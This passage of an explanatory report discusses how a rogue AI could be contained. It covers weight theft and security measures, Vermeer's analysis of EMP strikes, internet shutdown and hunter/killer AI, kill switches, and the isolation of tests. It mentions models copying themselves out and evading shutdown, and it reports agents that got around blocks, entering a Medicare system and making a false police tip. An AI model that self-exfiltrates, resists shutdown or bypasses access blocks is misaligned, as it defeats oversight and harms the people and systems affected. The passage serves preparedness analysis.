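A slow connection makes it harder to steal a model's weights over a network, but it doesn't stop an employee from copying them onto a portable drive, which can hold a large model. Selling access to the model also makes the weights harder to guard, because the company needs them wherever it answers customers' requests. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) notes that Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres.

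Developers disclose little about which attackers they could stop from stealing their models. The security standard Anthropic adopted for its stronger models in May 2025 was meant to resist most attackers, including organized criminals. It did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted the company, for instance with new attack methods or recruited insiders, although these attackers have the most to gain from stealing a model of military value.

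In April 2026 Anthropic's security team judged that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, and that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The company moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to the weights, and set its computing clusters to block unapproved outgoing traffic. These are sensible measures against both theft and a model trying to copy itself out. But Anthropic does not say that they would stop a major intelligence service, and even the NSA could not keep its own hacking tools secret.

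### Three emergency responses

If a dangerous AI escaped and spread around the world, people would have to stop it on computers they did not control. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) looked for responses that could work globally and that the United States could carry out alone at short notice.

The most drastic is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear warhead that explodes in space produces a burst of energy that can put damaging voltages through electronics on the ground. At its strongest, about 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. But each explosion would produce a field near that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has some 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering even a tenth of it would take

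0.1 × 150,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 explosions.

Nobody knows how much equipment these explosions would destroy. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the electromagnetic field tenfold, and large data centres may be built in ways that give similar protection. Power grids would probably suffer more, which might hurt the AI but would also cripple the people fighting it. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and retaliate, so the United States might start a nuclear war by trying to stop the AI.

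Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage, but the network has no central switch. Vermeer examines three ways to do it:

- Stopping the systems that choose routes for data would require control of nearly all the largest network companies, most of them probably outside the United States.
- Disabling the servers at the top of the internet's address book, which turns website names into numerical addresses, would be more practical. Twelve organizations run them, nine with headquarters in the United States. But stored copies would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
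- Physically disconnecting the network would mean dealing with more than a thousand exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchanges and some groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private links would remain.

Any of these might slow the AI's spread without removing it from the computers it had already reached. People would then have to hunt for it without the internet, while hospitals, banks and power companies also struggled to operate offline.

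The remaining option is to use other AI. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would multiply across computers and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed, and a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete it. The hunter could run on whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal computing time from scattered machines. But to beat a capable opponent, the hunter might need so much independence that its makers could not be sure of controlling it, and tighter restraints might make it too weak. Vermeer still thinks these tools, though speculative, are more likely to work than the other two responses.

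His pessimism applies to the case he chose, which excluded local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. That would be the obvious response if the AI were in only a few known places. He also excluded anything that needed lengthy negotiation with other countries, but he recommends that governments agree on a plan beforehand so that they can act together. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found that companies' safety frameworks contained no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Without such thresholds, an AI might spread while officials were still deciding whether to act.

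Companies are working on their own emergency shutoffs. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them. The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June showed that a company can switch off models on its own servers, at least when the models do not resist, but it could not switch off a stolen copy this way.

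### Which connections are worth cutting

Soares and Yudkowsky's objection that a useful AI has to affect the world also holds commercially, because customers pay for agents that can search websites, use company databases and send messages. When Anthropic withdrew its two models in June, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries. Some of those customers wanted the models to find and repair weaknesses in software, so disconnecting AI can also reduce safety. A company that voluntarily isolated its models would probably lose business to competitors that did not.

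Armed forces have similar reasons. By September 2025 Claude was in some cases the only advanced AI cleared for top-secret work, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic restricts surveillance use of Claude models, fueling tensions in Washington*. Even on a classified network, an AI is useful only if it has access to intelligence reports or plans. The Pentagon has also pressed for fewer limits, and in 2026 it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

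Isolating only the most dangerous tests would be much less of a burden. A hacking test lasts hours or days and usually needs no live websites, and no customer is waiting for the result. These tests are also unusually dangerous, because testers switch off safeguards, reward persistence and run the same exercise thousands of times. The case for strictly isolating them is very strong, and a company could physically disconnect the test machines instead of relying on software settings.

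But such a policy would not have prevented the Medicare breach or the false police tip. Those began as routine work, a question about medicine spending and example tasks on web pages, and nobody would have listed either as a dangerous test. Companies could run routine tests on saved copies of websites, though the tests would be somewhat less realistic. A copy of the Medicare portal would have tested the same research skills, and an agent that got around its blocks would not have entered a government system.
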